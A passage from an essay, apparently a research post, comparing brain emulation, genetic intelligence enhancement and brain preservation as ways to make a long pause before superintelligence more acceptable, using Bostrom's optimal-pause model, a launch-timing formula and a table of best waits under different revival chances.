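| Emulation with AI frozen at its 2026 level | 22 years | 51% | 64% |
| Biological enhancement, accelerated by ten years | 35 years | 34% | 49% |
| Biological enhancement | 45 years | 25% | 40% |

Reducing the ban's yearly risk of collapse from 3% to 2% helps every plan in the table. For a 22-year emulation project, this reduction helps as much as finishing about seven years early. It would also give ordinary safety researchers more time if both kinds of enhancement failed. This is the best argument for funding diplomacy and inspection methods before brain laboratories.

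Emulation beats biological enhancement on speed, but an emulated person starts out no smarter than the original. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that engineers could test changes on a brain in software but would still have to find out which ones make it smarter. It adds that most people working on emulation aren't studying the slow processes in neurons that thinking depends on.

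Genetic methods can use differences that already exist between people, and nobody has to die in a scan. Enhanced children would grow up with ordinary rights and choose their own careers, which makes enhancement easier to defend morally than using emulated workers, but some of them might choose to build AI. The blogger tsvibt (2025) defends human intelligence amplification with a reversal test in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, arguing that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the best one. This is reasonable over the long run, but during a race, greater intelligence might help AI developers more than safety researchers. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes restricting access as largely infeasible and morally fraught, so a project couldn't reserve enhancement for people who promised to work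 on safety.

Bostrom warns that a moratorium could come too early and discredit later ones, exempt military projects, drive work underground, or become permanent. He prefers to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly, when researchers can study the actual system. In his scenarios that start with a 50% risk of catastrophe, the best pause for people now alive lasts four months to four years, most often about 15 months. Emulation would take 7 to 20 months after AGI, so the first emulated people might arrive just as such a pause ended.

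### Could brain preservation make people willing to wait?

Bostrom's case for haste depends on how many people die while superintelligence is delayed. Zeleznikow-Johnston proposes using chemicals and cold to preserve the structure of dying people's brains, which would make those deaths less final. According to the Cryonics Society, neuroscientists in one survey gave a median 40% chance that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain, and doctors in another gave a median 25% chance of eventual revival.

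If everyone had a 25% chance of revival without superintelligence, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model would drop from 97% to about 72%. That is a large drop, but people would still be willing to accept a very high risk.

His timing model gives a better test. Before launch, people die at a rate *m₀* of 1/40 a year, and after a successful launch at a rate *m₁* of 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p₀* and declines at a continuous rate *r*. The launch date that maximises life expectancy is

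*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) ÷ (*m₀* − *m₁*)].

At that date, the gain from a little more safety work equals the loss from deaths in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. The table adds a chance of revival for everyone who dies during the wait. It assumes that revival follows a successful launch, that revived people also live 1,400 years on average, and that a failed launch destroys the preserved brains too.

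| Average chance of revival | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years |
| 2.5% | 9.6 years |
| 25% | 12.4 years |
| 50% | 17 years |
| 90% | 41 years |

In the 2.5% row, one dying person in ten gets good preservation and the doctors' estimate is right, which lengthens the best wait by only three months. To add the three years in the 25% row, good preservation would have to reach nearly everyone who dies. That is more than 60 million people a year, many of whom die suddenly or far from a hospital.

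Bostrom's calculations also suggest a limited effect. He considers a case where ordinary medicine cuts death rates to 1/1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes possible, which is better than preservation because nobody has to die first. If AGI is available immediately and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 when people value each future year 3% less than the one before. With a 1.5% discount, it grows to almost 15 years. He adds that the medical improvement needn't have happened yet, since people who see it coming already expect to live longer. Preservation could work the same way, but only for people who expect it to work.

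The argument is weakest for people who are about to die. Someone with days to live compares the chance that an immediate launch succeeds with the chance of being revived after a later, safer one. If launching now carries a 50% risk of failure, they would need a better than 50% chance of revival to prefer waiting. They would also have to accept that the person who wakes up, perhaps as an emulation, is really them.

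Zeleznikow-Johnston has a good reply to people who expect superintelligence to cure ageing but dismiss revival. If superintelligence will have almost unlimited power over biology, it is odd to be sure that it couldn't restore a well-preserved brain. Emulating such a brain might be easier than reversing ageing in a living body. This argument should raise the doctors' 25% estimate for anyone who expects superintelligence to be that powerful, as long as preservation keeps the structures that store memories.

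It is less clear that fear of death drives the race. Zeleznikow-Johnston concedes that the heads of the leading AI companies are middle-aged and that money and power are more likely motives. Preservation would take away one of their best public arguments for speed, but it would not make them stop. It would also persuade few people who care about future generations, because they already have strong reasons to accept a long delay.

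Brain preservation is a better investment than emulation for a funder who mainly wants to make it easier to wait for superintelligence. Laboratories can test how well preservation protects synapses without learning how neurons compute, so the work gives AI developers little they can use.
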